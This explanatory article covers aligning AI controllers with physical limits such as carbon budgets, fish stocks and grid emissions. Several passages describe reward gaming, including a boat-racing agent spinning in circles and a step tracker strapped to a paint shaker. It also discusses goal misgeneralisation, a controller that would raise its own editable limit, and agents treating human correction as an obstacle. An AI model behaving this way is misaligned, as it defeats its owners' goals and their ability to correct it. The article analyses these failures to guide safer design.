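# Giving AI systems objectives that track physical limits: methods and results in sustainability and energy control

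## What it would take for an objective to track a physical limit

A physical limit is a bound that the world imposes, regardless of what anyone measures. The atmosphere can hold only so much carbon dioxide (CO2) before warming passes a given temperature, a fish stock can support only so large a catch, and a power line overheats above a certain current. Companies now use AI systems to schedule machinery, cool buildings and balance electricity grids, and the systems' decisions bear on such limits. Designing a system to stay within a limit is difficult because the system has no access to the limit itself, only to measurements that relate to it more or less closely.

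Making an objective track a physical limit is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Much of that field deals with human wishes and values, on which people disagree. A limit on carbon is easier in some respects, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect regardless of who measures it. But there are several steps between the limit and an AI system's behaviour, and each can fail.

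### A plant with a carbon budget

Suppose a factory uses 10,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. The power stations that supply it emit 0.40 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so the factory's electricity causes 4,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The owner sets a budget of 3,000 tonnes a year. A budget is the share of a physical limit that someone assigns to one system over a stated period. The factory can meet it by using a quarter less electricity, by using the same amount at an average of 0.30 tonnes per MWh, or by combining the two. The owner has a software controller schedule the machines.

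In machine learning, the controller is called an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The state is everything about the plant and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as temperatures, the order book and the hour of the day. An action is a choice, such as whether to start a furnace now or in four hours. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines this method, reinforcement learning, as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The agent has to discover which actions bring the most reward by trying them, without being told which to take (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*).

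A Markov decision process combines these pieces into one mathematical object. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

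The right action for the plant's controller depends on whether 2,000 tonnes of the carbon budget remain or 20, and today's temperatures and orders don't provide that information. The state therefore has to include a running total of emissions. If E is the tonnes emitted so far this year, c the tonnes emitted per unit of electricity, and x the electricity the plant uses in an hour, the total after that hour is E + c·x.

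Suppose the reward for each hour is the value of the goods made minus the cost of the power. This reward doesn't include carbon, so a well-trained agent will follow the most profitable schedule, however much it emits. The owner could subtract a charge for every tonne emitted, but a lucrative enough order would still justify going over the budget. Alternatively, the owner could add a constraint, which is a condition the policy must meet regardless of the effect on the reward. Here, the constraint is that E is no more than 3,000 at the end of the year. Training methods exist for both approaches. The objective is the reward together with any such constraint. Minimising emissions alone would be a different objective, which the controller could achieve by shutting the plant.

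The controller receives an estimate of CO2 emissions, calculated by multiplying a meter reading by a published carbon figure. No sensor measures the CO2 itself, which leaves chimneys many kilometres away. The estimate is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

### Stocks, flows and two kinds of limit

Emissions, measured in tonnes per hour, are a flow that adds to the stock of CO2 in the air, and warming depends on the stock. *What is meant by 'stock' and 'flow'?*, from the London School of Economics (LSE), compares the atmosphere to a bathtub. The water is greenhouse gas, the taps are human emissions, and the drain is the oceans and plants. The level rises as long as more water comes in than goes out, even if someone is slowly closing the taps.

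The Global Carbon Project, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, projects fossil CO2 emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for the year, down 0.4%, and total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes when land-use change such as deforestation is included. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the same fossil figure and links the dip to the effect of the Iran conflict on oil use. Even with this small fall in the flow from fossil fuels, the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere rises because emissions still far exceed what oceans and plants remove.

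Some limits apply to a rate and others to a total, and a controller has to treat them differently. If the plant's grid connection can carry 2 megawatts, that limit on the rate applies at every moment, and unused capacity on Sunday can't offset an overload on Monday. The 3,000 tonnes are a limit on total emissions. The plant can emit them at any time during the year, but each tonne emitted permanently reduces what is left. If the plant continues at its old pace until the end of June, it will have emitted 2,000 tonnes and will have to run at half that pace for the rest of the year. To stay within the budget, a controller therefore has to forecast emissions as well as count them. A fishery combines both kinds of limit, because this year's safe catch depends on the size of the stock, which depends partly on last year's catch.

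The plant's count also goes back to zero every January and the atmosphere's does not. Ten years of perfect compliance still add 30,000 tonnes.

### From the limit to the behaviour

Between the limit and what the controller does lies a chain with five parts.

| Part of the chain | In the plant | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| True limit | The CO2 that the atmosphere can take before warming passes a chosen temperature | Scientists may misjudge the limit, or it may shift as the climate changes. |
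| Number assigned to the system | 3,000 tonnes a year | The shares of all emitters may add up to more than the limit allows. |
| Measurement | Metered electricity times a published carbon figure | The meter may drift, or the carbon figure may be out of date. |
| Training signal | Profit, with a charge or constraint on estimated tonnes | The signal may reward a schedule that the owner would reject on sight. |
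| Learned behaviour | The schedule that the controller runs | A policy that did well in training may do something else under new conditions. |

Doing a later step well does not correct an error in an earlier one. If the controller cuts electricity use to 7,500 MWh, the plant exactly meets its 3,000-tonne budget at the assumed carbon figure of 0.40 tonnes per MWh. But if the true figure is 0.45, the plant emits 3,375 tonnes while the record still shows 3,000.

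Alignment researchers distinguish specification gaming, a fault in the training signal, from goal misgeneralisation, a fault in what the agent has learned. Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes specification gaming as the case where the reward function reinforces behaviour the programmer did not want. His example is an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that ran up a high score by spinning in circles while on fire. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent's internal estimate of which plans are good matches the reward during training but departs from it in unfamiliar situations. For example, a controller trained in years when the grid was cleanest at night might learn to run at night, and keep doing so after solar farms have made midday cleaner.

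### Goodhart's law

A measure often tracks something well until somebody tries to change the measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the familiar wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The result is proxy failure, in which the proxy improves but what it stands for does not improve as intended.

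*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms behind the law, all of which the plant can illustrate. In the regressional case, the proxy is only imprecise. The schedule with the lowest reading ranks first partly by luck, so its real emissions are probably somewhat higher than measured. In the extremal case, the proxy holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it, as when a controller cuts purchased electricity so far that the plant starts up diesel generators that the grid meter does not cover. In the causal case, the plant acts on a sign of the goal instead of its cause, for example by putting efficiency labels on old machines, which saves no energy. The adversarial case requires another party with its own interests, such as a supplier who learns that the plant counts certificates and sells it worthless ones.

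El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that how much damage this does depends on the tail of ξ, the discrepancy between the measure M and the true goal G, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that as the tail of ξ grows heavier relative to G, the correlation between M and G among the cases that score best on M first falls towards zero, so pushing M further achieves nothing (the weak form of Goodhart's law). With a heavier tail still, the correlation turns negative, and pushing M further makes G worse (the strong form).

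Suppose a controller compares 1,000 schedules and picks the one with the lowest emissions reading. If every reading is within 50 tonnes of the truth, the chosen schedule emits at most 100 tonnes more than the best one available, an error the owner can accept. But suppose one schedule overloads a sensor so that it records nothing for half the year. Under that schedule the plant emits 4,000 tonnes but the sensor records only 2,000, so the controller picks it. If the controller had compared only ten schedules, that one probably wouldn't have been among them.

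### Why the question comes up with AI

Factory managers also respond to targets, and people were gaming environmental figures long before machine learning. AI searches more thoroughly, so it is more likely to find the odd, badly measured option. It also operates at a large physical scale. *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers* (Falk and Gaffney, 2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that put data centres' electricity use at around 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of world demand, and projected roughly 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. In 2025, electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by around 50%.

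Owen Gaffney, a co-founder of the climate organisation Exponential Roadmap Initiative, also worries that companies are building AI into the same economic systems that have pushed emissions up for a century or more (*ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney’s new article calls for “Earth Alignment” in AI development*, 2025). Efficiency gains may not help there, because cheaper use invites more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives driverless cars as an example. Automation cuts a vehicle's operational emissions by an average of 21%, but estimates of the extra travel it induces range from 2% to 47%, and over the full life cycle autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones. An objective measured in tonnes per kilometre would count the 21% cut as success even if total emissions,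 which are what affect the atmosphere, went up.

Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, a short commentary in the journal *Nature Sustainability*, proposed a principle to guide AI towards planetary stability. It has three criteria:

1. AI should speed up the transition to sustainable production and consumption in ways that respect planetary boundaries (a set of nine global environmental limits), or should at least not obstruct it.
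2. Access to AI tools for sustainability should be equitable, and AI should not concentrate power.
3. AI should support social cohesion and trust, and provide reliable information for looking after the planet.

The principle is mainly for governments, international organisations, companies and investors, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability*. Its proponents want public bodies to label AI systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as "high" or "unacceptable" risk, and want companies to report environmental and social effects. One proponent, Larosa, stresses in *Governing the Twin Transition for a Planet-Compatible Future* that this kind of alignment is a matter of degree, from strong alignment to strong misalignment.

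Falk and Gaffney's white paper of June 2026 applies the idea to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run computing on a global scale. They expect these companies to match new electricity demand with additional clean power in the same region, ideally hour by hour. They accept that emissions may rise for a time, provided the companies disclose the rise and state when an absolute decline will follow. They also want computing to go first to applications that could cut emissions by billions of tonnes.

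None of this is an objective in the machine-learning sense. The three criteria do not specify a quantity to maximise, a threshold or a method of measurement, and two of them concern things like trust and power, which meters do not record. The owner of the plant could endorse all three and still not know whether the budget should be 3,000 tonnes or 2,000. The white paper comes closer, since an auditor could check hourly matching or an absolute decline, but it leaves pilot metrics to a proposed programme with the companies. It also rejects offsetting the emissions that AI enables against those it helps to avoid in a single carbon account, which is roughly what a reward function would need. These choices are reasonable for a principle of governance, but they do not solve the engineering problem.

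Two other proposals seem closer to something a control engineer could use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing optimisation with satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of the most, and capping resource use so that efficiency gains cannot lead to further growth. Pérez-Ortiz wants designers to treat ecological limits as constraints from the outset. In the plant, a cap is the condition that E stays at or below 3,000. Neither work explains how to train a system to obey a cap or constraint.

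### Measured targets and human approval

Physical quantities may make better targets than human preferences. Silver and Sutton point out that developers usually train language models on human judgements of an output, made before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot find strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose grounded rewards, which come from the environment, and suggest that an agent meant to reduce global warming could take its reward from observed CO2 levels.

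Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, criticize training on approval more directly. They argue that it teaches models to agree with users who are wrong, and that raters who lack the expertise to judge an answer reward fluency, confidence and length. They prefer to check a system against an external measure, such as a forecasting score. Their targets are competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness rather than physical limits, but the reasoning applies well to physical limits too, because a persuasive report may raise a rating without lowering the tonnage.

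The argument seems strongest where an instrument can measure what matters almost directly. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of angling the turbines in a wind farm to get the most energy, where the objective is clear and success is directly measurable, and contrasts it with conservation work, where people dispute the objective itself. Silver and Sutton's climate example is harder than it looks, because the 1,000 tonnes that the plant is trying to save amount to about one part in 43 million of this year's global CO2 emissions. No measurement of the atmosphere could show whether the controller performed well in a given week. A usable reward has to come from something that responds to the controller's actions, such as metered electricity, which is again a proxy.

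In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, an assistant works to improve a user's fitness, and its reward depends partly on the number of steps the user walks. Byrnes replies that the reward counts the steps a wearable tracker registers, so an agent could raise it by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. The problem can also arise more subtly, without deliberate tampering, because an agent running a plant gets the same reward whether the plant has no leak or has one that its sensors miss.

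Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback, such as reports of satisfaction, could adjust the reward function over time, so that people correct a badly chosen signal before it does much harm, though they grant that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Byrnes agrees that the cycle of training, inspecting and correcting works today, but expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. A factory scheduling program is far from planning that well. The more immediate problem is that somebody has to notice the error first, and satisfied users may not. Physical targets have an advantage here because an auditor can install a second meter or compare the readings with fuel records, while there is no equivalent check on a rater's approval.

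Somebody has to choose the budget of 3,000 tonnes, however, because no instrument produces that figure. A perfectly accurate meter would work just as well with a budget of 3,500 tonnes.

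## Turning a physical limit into a number for one system

The plant's 3,000-tonne figure tracks the physical limit only if it was derived from that limit, rather than picked because it sounded achievable. To derive it, someone chooses a level of damage to avoid, estimates how much CO2 the world can emit before reaching it, divides that amount among emitters and spreads the plant's share over the years. Scientists can estimate the amount of CO2, within a wide margin, but the other steps are choices about risk and fairness.

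### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries, which AI should respect under the Earth alignment principle, are the best-known list of global limits. Scientists proposed them in 2009. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany describes the nine boundaries as guardrails that keep the Earth stable. Its diagram shows the safe operating space in green, increasing risk in yellow and danger in red. Crossing a boundary therefore means that risk is rising, but it does not necessarily cause immediate collapse.

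Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the institute's yearly assessment, the Planetary Health Check (2026). *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within safe limits globally, and particle levels exceed those limits in some regions, including South Asia.

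The climate boundary is hard to turn into a budget because the world has already passed it, leaving no emissions to share out. The boundary is a CO2 concentration of 350 parts per million, and the Global Carbon Project expects the concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million this year. Planners who need a positive number of tonnes usually start from a temperature limit instead.

### The remaining carbon budget

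The warming that CO2 causes is nearly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the ratio at about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt). For any chosen temperature there is therefore a total that humanity can emit. The part not yet emitted is the remaining carbon budget, B:

B = (T_limit − T_so far − T_other − T_later) / k − F

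T_limit is the chosen temperature, and T_so far is the warming that humans have caused. T_other is future warming from causes other than CO2, such as methane. T_later is any further warming from past CO2 after emissions stop, for which the central estimate is about zero. k is the ratio of warming to emissions, and F is an allowance for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

For a limit of 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues take 1.24 °C as the warming so far, averaged over 2016–2025, and 0.10 °C for other causes. That leaves 0.16 °C, which corresponds to about 356 Gt. The count starts in the middle of that decade, so they subtract the 213 Gt emitted since then and 7 Gt for feedbacks, which leaves about 136 Gt. These inputs are rounded, and the published estimate is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, a little more than three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. It gives a 50% chance of staying below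 1.5 °C. Other temperatures and other odds give very different budgets:

| Temperature limit | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 210 Gt | 130 Gt | 80 Gt | 30 Gt |
| 1.7 °C | 650 Gt | 500 Gt | 390 Gt | 300 Gt |
| 2.0 °C | 1,310 Gt | 1,050 Gt | 860 Gt | 690 Gt |

The percentages reflect only the uncertainty in k. The budget could be around 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how far the world cuts methane and other non-CO2 emissions, and 200 Gt is more than the central estimate for 1.5 °C. When Forster and colleagues include further uncertainties, some budgets for a high chance of staying within a low warming limit are negative. With a negative budget, the world could return to the limit only by removing CO2 from the air.

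### Why the estimate keeps changing

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 500 Gt, counted from the start of 2020. The figure is now about 370 Gt lower. Emissions account for roughly 250 Gt of the difference, and the remaining third or so comes from changes in the science. About 100 Gt of that comes from better models of aerosols, airborne particles whose cooling masks some of the warming until air pollution falls. Smaller revisions make up the rest.

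Revisions can also raise the remaining budget. The world emitted about 42 Gt in 2025, yet the estimated remaining budget for 1.5 °C stayed at 130 Gt. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. In the formula, lowering the estimate of past warming by 0.01 °C adds 22 Gt to the budget. A newer version of one temperature dataset contributed to the revision.

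In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C at 150 Gt of CO2. Its previous edition gave 170 Gt for 1.5 °C, 525 Gt for 1.7 °C and 1,055 Gt for 2 °C, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The 1.5 °C estimate fell by 20 Gt between editions, although the world emitted more than 40 Gt in that time. Estimates of past emissions also change. Carbon Brief reports that the 2026 edition raised historical fossil emissions by around 0.3 Gt a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought.

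### Dividing the budget

The atmosphere responds to total emissions, so physics does not determine how much any one country or factory should be allowed to emit. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2017) describes three steps for turning a planetary boundary into a national one: assess how the boundary varies across the globe, analyse the world economy, and address equity. The first step is easy for CO2, which has the same effect wherever it is emitted, and harder for water, where the state of the local river matters. CONCITO's *Planetary Politics* examines ten studies that scale the boundaries down to countries. The two main challenges it identifies are choosing a sharing rule and translating global indicators into usable national ones.

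One rule gives everyone an equal share. Dividing 150 Gt among about 8.3 billion people gives each person 18 tonnes, to last indefinitely. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get roughly 26 Gt. It emits about 12 Gt of fossil CO2 a year, 32% of the global total according to the Global Carbon Project, so its share would last around two years.

Past emissions can raise or lower a country's share. Under grandfathering, each country's share is proportional to its current emissions, which would give China 48 Gt, nearly twice its equal share. Under a rule of historical responsibility, a country subtracts what it has already emitted from its fair share of all that humanity can ever emit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and has produced roughly a quarter of all fossil CO2, so under this rule it used up its share long ago. The result also depends on the year the count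 starts.

A least-cost rule puts the cuts wherever they are cheapest. Suppose the plant and its neighbour must together cut 1,000 tonnes. Each extra tonne costs the plant €0.05 more than the one before, and costs the neighbour €0.20 more. The total cost is lowest when the last tonne costs the same at both sites, which happens when the plant cuts 800 tonnes and the neighbour 200. That costs €20,000, compared with €31,250 if each cuts 500. But the plant's own costs rise from €6,250 to €16,000, and the rule doesn't determine who should pay for the cuts.

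These rules give the plant very different budgets. At this year's rate of 43.3 Gt, the world would emit 150 Gt in about three and a half years, so grandfathering would give the plant about 13,900 tonnes for all time. That would last less than five years at 3,000 tonnes a year, or about nine years if the owner lowered the annual budget in a straight line from 3,000 tonnes to zero. If the owner aims for 2 °C and uses the 1,050 Gt estimate, the plant's share is about 97,000 tonnes, enough for 32 years at 3,000 tonnes a year. An equal share per person is difficult to apply to a factory. With 100 employees, the plant could claim 1,800 tonnes, but the employees would need those tonnes to heat their homes and get to work.

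The shares also have to use the same accounting as the total. National inventories for 2023 added up to 45.7 Gt of CO2-equivalent greenhouse gases. That is 10.6 Gt less than Forster and colleagues' main estimate, mostly because countries count forest growth on managed land as their own removal of carbon, even where the trees grow faster because of extra CO2 in the air. If officials took a global budget from the scientific estimate but used the inventories to check compliance, every country could stay within its share while the world exceeded the total.

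### When the limit changes halfway through the year

Suppose that at the end of June, after a new assessment, the regulator cuts the plant's annual limit by 20%, from 3,000 to 2,400 tonnes. The plant has already emitted 2,000 tonnes, so its remaining allowance falls by 60%, from 1,000 to 400 tonnes. At 0.40 tonnes per MWh, 400 tonnes covers 1,000 MWh of electricity, but the plant normally uses 5,000 MWh in half a year.

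If L is the limit, E the emissions so far and f the fraction by which the limit falls, the remainder shrinks by a fraction fL/(L − E), so the same revision removes a larger share of the remainder the later it comes. A cut of more than a third at the end of June would put the plant over its limit immediately, and no schedule could bring it back under. The same is true of the global budget. The scientific revisions since 2021, about 120 Gt, equal only around 4% of all the CO2 that people could ever emit while keeping warming within 1.5 °C, but 24% of what remained in 2020.

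A controller could prepare for this by holding some of the budget in reserve. Albrecher and Muler (2026), in *Optimal Abatement Schedules for Excess Carbon Emissions Towards a Net-Zero Target*, work out how a country, company or person should use up a budget that changes at random. In their model the budget available at time t, before subtracting the entity's own emissions, is

X_t = x + μt + σW_t

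where x is the starting amount, μ the expected trend, σ the size of the fluctuations and W_t a random path. The entity earns a profit from emitting, plus a reward for every moment at which some budget remains. Earlier research had found that the best plan is to emit at the maximum rate while the budget is above a certain level and to stop completely below it. Few factories could run like that, so Albrecher and Muler require that the emission rate never rise. The best plan is then to lower the rate permanently each time the remaining budget reaches a new low.

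The model covers only emissions that the entity could avoid, and someone has to assign a value to keeping some budget unspent. Its random path also has no sudden jumps, such as a regulator's 20% cut. Still, the model gives a reason to slow down before the budget is nearly gone. More simply, the plant's owner could plan for 2,400 tonnes from January and release the other 600 late in the year if no cut has come. Some production would be lost or delayed as a result.

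The controller needs the limit as an input that people can update. If its designers train it only with a limit of 3,000 tonnes, its policy may treat 2,000 tonnes in June as acceptable even after a new rule changes the limit. They could instead include the current value of L − E in the state and train the controller on many limits, including some that change mid-year. This would train it to adjust its schedule to a new limit without retraining.

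An editable limit can be changed by the wrong person, such as a manager whose bonus depends on output. If the controller has write access, its objective also favors raising the limit, because setting L to 3,500 satisfies the constraint as well as saving 500 tonnes does, without changing how the plant runs. It seems sensible for someone with no stake in the plant's output to set the limit, for the controller to have read-only access, and for the owner to keep a dated record of every change and the reason for it. The owner might also apply cuts at once but require a second approval for increases, although this would sometimes delay an increase justified by better data.

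### Fish stocks and the northern cod

Unlike the carbon budget, a fish stock replenishes itself. In the simplest model, a stock of B tonnes grows each year by

rB(1 − B/K)

where K is the size the stock would reach without fishing and r is its growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. Growth is greatest when the stock is half of K, and it then equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock. With K at 1,000,000 tonnes and r at 0.4, it is 100,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 500,000.

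Fixing the quota at that figure is dangerous. If a bad year leaves 400,000 tonnes of fish, growth drops to 96,000, the fleet still takes 100,000, and the gap widens each year. Managers can instead set the quota as a share of the estimated stock, here 20%, so that the catch falls when the stock does. But this rule depends on an accurate estimate. If managers believe there are 1,000,000 tonnes of fish when there are 500,000, they will allow a catch of 200,000, or 40% of the real stock. In this model, fishing at 40% year after year drives the stock towards zero.

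Catches of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at around 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and foreign trawlers took much of this. After Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977, the government aimed to let fleets take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Its scientists estimated the stock partly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Those rates stayed high while the stock declined, because crews were getting better at finding fish and the remaining cod gathered in dense groups. Catch rates were therefore an unreliable proxy for abundance during the decline, when managers most needed an accurate estimate.

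In 1989 the scientists concluded that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two. Keeping to the target rate would have meant a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's 266,000. The government was wary of the effect on jobs and set the quota at 235,000. It was still 190,000 tonnes in 1991. In February 1992 the government cut that year's quota to 120,000, and on 2 July the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. He announced a two-year closure, but apart from limited inshore fishing, the fishery stayed closed until 2024.

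Researchers still debate how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse. The quotas were too high in any case, first because the assessment was wrong and then because the government did not follow the corrected one. An automated system that set quotas from the same catch rates would have repeated the assessment error. It might have followed the corrected assessment, but only if ministers had let it.

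### Why an efficiency target sets no limit

Companies often set a target for emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. Suppose the plant meets a target of cutting emissions per unit by 10% but makes 20% more goods. Its total emissions are then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what they were, rising from 4,000 tonnes to 4,320. With a 10% cut per unit, total emissions rise whenever output grows by more than about 11%.

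Sometimes the efficiency improvement itself causes the growth. Economists call the share of the expected saving lost this way the rebound effect. A rebound above 100% is known as the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. The plant expected to save 400 tonnes and instead emitted 320 more, which would be a rebound of 180% if efficiency caused all the extra sales. If a booming market caused them, there would be no rebound, but the atmosphere would receive the same 4,320 tonnes. Measured rebounds for single uses such as home heating are usually well below 100%, so efficiency often does save energy, but an efficiency target cannot guarantee it.

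A learning system can also improve a ratio without making anything more efficient. Suppose 800 of the plant's 4,000 tonnes come from heating and lighting, regardless of output, and each of its 10,000 products adds 0.32 tonnes. The average is 0.40 tonnes per product. If the controller doubles production, emissions rise to 7,200 tonnes and the average falls to 0.36. An agent whose reward depends on the average would be rewarded for a 10% improvement. The same schedule would exceed a cap of 3,000 tonnes long before the end of the year.

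## Choosing the emissions signal: average or marginal

The plant's emissions count depends on its carbon figure of 0.40 tonnes per MWh. The right figure changes hourly with the mix of power stations. It also depends on what the owner wants to know, because the plant's share of the grid's total emissions can differ greatly from the emissions it would add by starting a furnace now.

### How a grid meets demand

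Power stations offer electricity at different prices. The grid operator calls on them from cheapest to most expensive, known as the merit order, until supply equals demand. Wind, solar and nuclear stations usually come first because they cost little to run, and coal and gas follow in an order that depends on fuel prices. Electricity Maps' *From power markets to reality* defines the last station needed to meet demand as the marginal power plant. When a factory switches on another machine, a nuclear station already at full output can't produce more, so the marginal plant supplies the extra electricity.

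Average carbon intensity divides the grid's emissions evenly over all its electricity. If station k produces p_k MWh in an hour and emits e_k tonnes per MWh, then

average = Σ e_k p_k / Σ p_k

Marginal carbon intensity is the extra emissions caused by a small extra demand. If E(D) is the grid's total emissions when demand is D, and ε is a small increase, then

marginal = (E(D + ε) − E(D)) / ε

The marginal rate can differ between places on the same grid because a full power line may prevent the cheapest available station from serving a town. Researchers call the local figure the locational marginal emission rate.

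The two definitions can give very different emissions estimates for the same job. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows*, West, Moawad and colleagues (2025) estimated the emissions of seven scientific computing jobs both ways. One bioinformatics job used 21 kilowatt-hours, or 4.3 kg of CO2-equivalent at the average rate and 15.0 kg at the marginal rate. The marginal figure was higher for all seven jobs, by a factor of 1.4 to 4.7.

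A controller that moves work between hours can lower emissions calculated at the average rate while raising those calculated at the marginal rate. Suppose the plant uses 5,000 MWh by day, when solar power brings the average rate down to 0.20 tonnes per MWh, and 5,000 MWh at night, when the average is 0.60. Suppose the marginal generator burns coal by day, at 0.90 tonnes per MWh, and gas at night, at 0.40. If the controller moves 2,500 MWh from night to day, the plant's emissions at the average rate fall from 4,000 to 3,000 tonnes, which exactly meets the budget. But the coal stations emit 2,250 tonnes more and the gas stations only 1,000 tonnes less, so the grid's emissions rise by 1,250 tonnes.

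### A grid with three generators

In *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025) use a three-generator grid small enough to work through by hand. Their two cases differ only in which generator is dirty.

| Generator | Capacity | Cost per MWh | Tonnes per MWh, Case I | Tonnes per MWh, Case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 25 MW | $6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
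| Middle | 20 MW | $8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Most expensive | 10 MW | $10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Three consumers together want 48 MW but could manage with 32 MW. A megawatt-hour is worth $18 to the first, $20 to the second and $21 to the third. Each also counts a tonne of CO2 as a $20 cost and uses the grid's average emissions intensity to calculate how many tonnes it is responsible for.

At 48 MW, the cheapest generator supplies 25 MW, the middle one 20 and the most expensive 3. In Case I, an hour of this emits 25 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 37.6 tonnes (Jiang and colleagues give 37), an average of 0.78 per MWh. This adds a carbon cost of almost $16 per MWh to the $10 price. The total is more than any of the consumers would pay, so they all cut back to their minimum. Demand falls to 32 MW and emissions to 29.2 tonnes, so the consumers give up a third of their electricity to cut emissions by a little over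 a fifth. The cleanest generator's output falls by 3 MWh and the middle one's by 13. Because the dirtiest generator is also the cheapest, it keeps running at full output, and the average intensity rises to 0.91 even though total emissions fall.

Case II starts at 20 tonnes of emissions, an average of 0.42 tonnes per MWh. The carbon cost is only about $8 per MWh, and only the first consumer finds electricity slightly too expensive. It cuts its use by 1.3 MW, which lowers the average to 0.40 and the full cost to $18 per MWh, equal to what the electricity is worth to it. Emissions fall to 18.7 tonnes. Each megawatt-hour saved avoids one tonne, two and a half times the average rate, but the low average gives consumers little reason to save more.

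The marginal rate would have worked better in Case II. At 1.0 tonne per MWh, power from the most expensive generator would cost $30 with carbon included, and the consumers would have cut at least 3 MW and shut that generator down. In Case I the marginal rate is 0.2, which gives a full cost of $14, so nobody would have cut anything and emissions would have stayed at 37.6 tonnes. That outcome is better by the consumers' own valuation. The 16 MWh they gave up under the average signal were worth $322 to them and would have cost $134 to generate, so they lost a net $188 to save 8.4 tonnes. They 
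valued a tonne at $20, but saving each one cost them about $22. An owner with a fixed cap might still want to save those 8.4 tonnes, but could not tell from the marginal rate for the first megawatt-hour that cutting later ones would save three times as much.

Jiang and colleagues then restricted one of the power lines. Two generators became marginal at the same time, and in Case II the consumers no longer cut demand.

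They also ran a standard test grid with 73 connection points, 158 generators and 51 consumers that could each cut their demand by up to a fifth. When the consumers' carbon costs were between $10 and $40 a tonne, nothing changed. Between $30 and $60, they saved 34 of 8,550 MWh and cut emissions by 33 of 3,002 tonnes. Between $80 and $100, they saved 391 MWh (4.6%) and 321 tonnes (10.7%). Each MWh saved avoided about 0.96 tonnes in the $30–60 run, the rate the model assigns to coal, and 0.82 tonnes in the $80–100 run. The average signal stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 tonnes per MWh throughout, so it understated the benefit of saving electricity by more than half.

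The model lets these consumers respond to the average that results from their own response, whereas real consumers see the average from the last time the market cleared. With carbon costs of $50 to $80, consumers who acted on the old average of 0.351 cut consumption so much that the average fell to 0.336, a level at which some of them would have preferred to keep running.

### Large changes in demand

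The marginal rate is exact only while the marginal plant has capacity to spare. A data centre can change its demand by hundreds of megawatts within an hour, which may involve several power stations. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, measured how much this matters on PJM, the largest grid in the United States. For an increase of size Δ they calculate

(E(D + Δ) − E(D)) / Δ

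which is the marginal formula with a large step in place of a tiny one. They do the same for decreases, and call the result the directional carbon intensity.

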